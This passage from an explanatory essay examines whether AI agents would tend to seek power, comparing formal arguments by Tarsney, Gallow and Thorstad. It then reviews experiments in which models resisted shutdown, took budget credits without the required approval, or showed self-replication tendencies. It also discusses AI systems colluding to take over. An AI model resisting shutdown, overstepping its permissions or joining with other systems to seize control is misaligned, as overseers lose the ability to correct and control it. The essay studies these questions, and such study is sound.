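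The step holds if the alternative gives every outcome some probability whatever the agent does. Suppose that probability is always at least 0.05. Near-absolute power, as defined here, includes every lottery that gives each outcome at least 0.01, so it contains all the alternative's lotteries, whose probabilities all exceed that minimum by at least 0.04. By Proposition 2, every agent that prefers some outcome to another chooses near-absolute power, just as it would choose absolute power.

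This second case is more realistic, because agents can rarely make anything certain, but it still matters how reliable the alternative is. If the alternative gives either the first or the second outcome a probability of 0.999, agents that like one of those outcomes best will turn down power that offers only 0.98, but would accept power that offered 0.9998. An agent that wants only to finish a task, and can already do so almost without fail, may have little use for near-absolute power.

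### A world of many powerful agents

Tarsney contrasts an agent within reach of absolute power with one in a world like that of humans today, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope to come close to it. In that second world, seeking power usually carries great risks and closes off attractive options, such as a quiet private life. People may also find absolute power undesirable in itself, since, as Thorstad points out, most find world domination unappealing. If future AI agents live in such a world, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

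But having many agents doesn't by itself make success unlikely. Carlsmith expects somewhat weaker AI systems to exist before the first superintelligent one, and people could use them to improve security and watch for misbehaviour. Competing projects would probably have powerful systems too. These systems could stop any single AI from taking over, but people would then depend on them not to join forces or independently abandon their duties. If a group of AI systems could easily take over together, the group's chance of success might be close to 1 even though each member would fail alone.

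The members might cooperate because they share goals, or because each expects to gain from a deal. A deal gives each member only part of the control, which makes the gamble less attractive. The agent with q = 0.3 and f = 0.2 would try for absolute power at any chance of success above 12.5%. If its share of a joint success were worth 0.5, it would need a chance above 0.1/0.3, or about 33%.

An agent that seeks power would not necessarily try to take it from others. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering pizza. Everyone prefers mushrooms and green peppers, but each person would go along with anyone else's suggestion. Each person can therefore bring about any possible order, so by Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power at once.

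This is possible because the definition takes the other people's behaviour as given. If absolute power meant getting any outcome whatever the others did, at most one person could have it, since two people could insist on different pizzas. Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, power must be at least partly rivalrous, so that one agent's gain is another's loss. He does not prove this, and suggests working out formally when disempowering others is itself a convergent instrumental goal.

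Earlier work answers part of the question. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos's write-up of a project supervised by Alexander Turner, adapts Turner's earlier measure of power to several players by taking the other players' strategies as given. The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The sum of the players' powers is at least this total, and equals it if and only if the players are at a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing strategy alone.

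A coin game illustrates the result. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ, so their scores always add up to 0. If both players always show heads, the first wins every time, but the second could win every time by switching to tails. Each therefore has a power of 1, and their powers add up to 2. If both show heads and tails at random with equal probability, neither can do better than 0 on average, and their powers add up to 0. Better play leaves fewer mistakes for an opponent to exploit, and Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable.

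Stavrianos suspects the opposite extreme when all players have identical rewards, with each player having as much power as if it could choose everyone's actions. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, describes a partial result, that power is not scarce in games where everyone receives the same payoff. The pizza group is close to this case because its members want the same toppings. Neither result covers agents whose goals are unrelated, such as two independent random agents.

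## Why do other philosophers doubt that this tells us about real AI agents?

Gallow also asks what an agent with random desires would choose, but concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. Part of the disagreement with Tarsney is only apparent, because they compare different things. The rest depends on what counts as an outcome.

### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow samples the agent's desires under three conditions. First, every outcome has the same average utility across the desires that might be sampled. Second, an outcome's utility is as likely to be above this average by any given amount as below it by the same amount. Third, the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

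Under these conditions, for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. Let D(w) be the utility of outcome w, measured from the average, and let P_A(w) be the probability of w if the agent chooses act A. Act A is better than act B when

$$\sum_w \big(P_A(w)-P_B(w)\big)\,D(w)>0$$

Changing the sign of every D(w) changes the sign of the sum, and the reversed desires are exactly as likely as the original ones. So A is as likely to be better than B as B is to be better than A.

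Tarsney's symmetry condition shuffles utilities among outcomes, whereas Gallow's reverses them, so that an agent that wants only one outcome becomes an agent that dreads only one. Gallow's conditions therefore rule out a population in which nearly everyone is hard to please. Tarsney allows such populations, and in one of them about twice as many agents preferred the lottery (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) as preferred (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Under Gallow's conditions, the two preferences are equally common.

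Convergence is possible even when any two acts are evenly matched. Suppose the left branch lets the agent choose between outcomes a and b, while the right branch leads to c. If the three utilities come from the same distribution and never tie, a and b each have an even chance of beating c, but the agent goes left with probability 2/3, as at the earlier fork between shutdown and two lasting states. Gallow's result concerns single acts or complete plans, each of which gives one lottery, whereas Tarsney compares positions from which the agent can still choose the best of several lotteries.

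Gallow uses the same reasoning to derive a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In one example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are 30 prizes, the agent waits on the first day with probability 29/30.

A bias towards keeping one's desires has a similar source. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose *a* or *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Getting *a* with the old desires and getting *a* with the new ones count as different outcomes. Keeping its desires therefore leaves two of the three outcomes open, so the agent keeps them with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects even goal preservation, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it still has.

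The remaining bias favours acts that leave less to chance. Gallow assumes that all utilities follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the acts share no outcomes. Suppose one act leads to a single certain outcome, a second to one of two equally likely outcomes, and a third to one of four. Averaging over several outcomes pulls expected utility towards the middle, so the certain act is more often the best, and also more often the worst. The probabilities of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29% respectively, although in a comparison of any two of the acts, each is equally likely to be better.

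Gallow doubts that these biases point towards seizing power. An agent that improves its own intelligence may leave more to chance, since it cannot foresee what its improved self will choose. An agent that eliminates humanity may face fewer choices afterwards, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

A bias towards having choices is not even a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death, and faces the same choice each time it survives, for up to nine rounds. It has ten possible plans, only one of which is to stop at once, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will play at least once with probability 90%. The example depends on treating "alive after one round" and "alive after no rounds" as outcomes that the agent might value quite differently.

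### Can different acts lead to the same outcome?

In a *small-world* decision, different acts can lead to the same outcome. Gallow argues that real decisions are *grand-world*, because each outcome includes what the agent did to reach it. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to use humanity's atoms for something else. Leaving the interruption out of the outcomes means assuming that the agent doesn't mind it.

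Most of Tarsney's relations then do not rank any positions. Inclusion and interiority require the better position to offer all of the other's lotteries, and it can offer none. Permuted interiority requires room to spare in every direction, including towards outcomes the position cannot reach. Absolute power is also impossible, as Tarsney accepts it may be when outcomes are divided finely enough. Gallow proves that each of n acts in a grand-world decision has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, or 25% when there are three, so no choice can be certain.

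Permuted inclusion still applies, because relabelling can match the outcomes on one branch with those on another. Tarsney proves only that it is weakly convergent, and his example of an even contest uses two branches with the same three outcomes. A stronger result holds when the branches share no outcomes.

Suppose a relabelling turns Y's lotteries into some, but not all, of X's. Suppose also that an agent values one of X's remaining lotteries above every lottery in this copy of Y, and gives each of Y's outcomes the utility of its counterpart in X plus a very small bonus. This agent slightly prefers Y to the copy, but still prefers X to Y. Agents like this one have positive probability, and they make a preference for X more likely than a preference for Y when the two would otherwise be equally likely. The relabelling can always swap outcomes in pairs here, so the earlier problem with other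 permutations does not arise.

Grand-world decisions therefore still favour the branch with more options, as in the example with a, b and c, but the effect can be tiny. Suppose Y offers an even lottery over two outcomes, while X offers a choice between two lotteries over two other outcomes, one with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other with these reversed. If an agent's utilities for the four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, it chooses X about 50.5% of the time.

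A grand-world description also lets an agent care about how it gains power. Tarsney concedes that if agents can be averse to seeking power, no goal is absolutely convergent, since a strong enough aversion could outweigh anything else. But he sees no reason to think an aversion is more likely than an attraction when we don't know an agent's preferences, so random agents might still favour power on balance.

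For example, suppose that going left in the choice between a, b and c means seizing power. Half of all agents feel so strongly about seizing power that nothing else affects their choice, and half of these like it and half dislike it. The other agents have no such feelings and go left with probability 2/3. The probability that an agent seizes power is then 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 58%.

Tarsney's theorems do not cover agents that are averse or attracted to power itself, a case he leaves to future work. An aversion to power lowers the utility of every outcome on one branch together, but his symmetry condition treats those outcomes as no more closely related than any others. An observer who knew that developers had successfully trained the agent to avoid power also could no longer reasonably treat aversion and attraction as equally likely.

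### Counting sheep, and other possible values

Thorstad criticises the theorems of Turner and colleagues and does not mention Tarsney's, but some of the objections apply to both. Thorstad's main example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make an agent safe by teaching it about Dreamland.

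One might reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will choose, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

This objection carries over to permuted inclusion. Suppose seizing power lets an agent bring about any of 10 outcomes, while Dreamland offers 90 ways of counting sheep. If all 100 are separate outcomes and no two have the same utility, a random agent enters Dreamland with probability 90%. If the 90 ways of counting sheep are a single outcome, the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

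Tarsney's conditions do not settle how finely to divide outcomes, and it is hard to see how to settle this without some idea of which differences the agent cares about. The objection does not apply to inclusion and interiority, because Dreamland does not offer the lotteries available outside it. But neither relation ranks any options in grand-world decisions.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity, and matters mainly once an agent is already trying to disempower humanity. This objection applies less to Tarsney, whose results concern power in general, though they too leave open how much power an agent would seek and at whose expense.

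Another objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by permuting its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but it is no accident that Thorstad is not such a person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI system that can learn about morality might reliably come to prefer shutting down to harming people, even if most permutations of its values would favour something else.

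The objection counts against using Tarsney's theorems to forecast what a trained AI system will do, because the people who trained it know something about its goals. It does not refute the theorems themselves, because their probabilities represent the beliefs of an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals. Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of future AI agents will be random or close to it, and he allows that these agents might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

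Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about a 2023 model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. In their model, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training, so training places no limits on what it values in new situations. Thorstad replies that current AI systems learn general features of situations. For example, a system that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

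This is a good reason to reject equal probabilities, but it does not show that systems learn the goals their developers intend. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. As an illustration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent.

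### Experiments on AI models

Experiments could test whether AI systems behave like the agents a mathematical theorem describes, though they couldn't refute the theorem itself. An experiment that closely matched Tarsney's model would give an agent many goals, chosen without favouring any outcome, and offer it the same choice between more and less power under each goal. The experiments described here mostly keep the task the same and vary the circumstances or instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that many also rely on proxies for power-seeking, such as refusing to shut down.

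In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

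In a follow-up with three models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. An agent trying to preserve itself would have had more reason to resist after hearing that, so unclear instructions probably explain the original behaviour better than a drive to survive.

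In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents working on software and command-line tasks, and gave the models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in the three settings. The highest rate for any model in any setting was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. An agent that cared only about finishing its task would have tried to continue far more often.

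Some models did say that the task came first, in 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the setting. But in the setting with the most non-compliance, the most common stated reason was that the request seemed suspicious. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time in that setting when Biyani and colleagues tested it without a way to verify requests, compared with 0% in the main tests. Resistance to shutdown can therefore reflect doubt about who is giving the order. The reasons models give may also differ from the actual causes of their behaviour.

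In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested more directly whether models respond to how useful an action is. They gave ten models seven tasks, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times. In one task, an agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. Models took shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86.

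Blocking the official way to complete the task increased the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. In versions where the shortcut was permitted, models took it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and less than 1% when it was useless. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference on average. This is evidence that models sometimes take an action because it is useful for their task. But the goal was always to complete an assigned task, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say such evidence does not by itself establish convergence across final goals.

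Instructions can also change these behaviours directly. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes tests for behaviours such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed them about 82% of the time when the prompt ended with text encouraging instrumental behaviour, and about 3% of the time when that text discouraged it. These tests may measure obedience as much as reasoning about means and ends.

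In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did vary what agents valued. They simulated a community of 25 agents, all running GPT-4o, that had to earn resources at shared factories to stay alive. The agents could also give each other resources or attack each other. In different runs, prompts emphasised or removed one of ten human values, such as benevolence, tradition or power. GPT-5 then searched the logs for seven behaviours, including power-seeking.

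For most of these behaviours, emphasising a value and removing it had opposite effects. Betrayal correlated at 0.87 with emphasising power and at −0.87 with removing it. A convergent behaviour would remain common across very different values. But the ten values tested are ones psychologists use to describe people, and are far from a random sample of possible goals. The prompts also left in place whatever tendencies GPT-4o had acquired in training.
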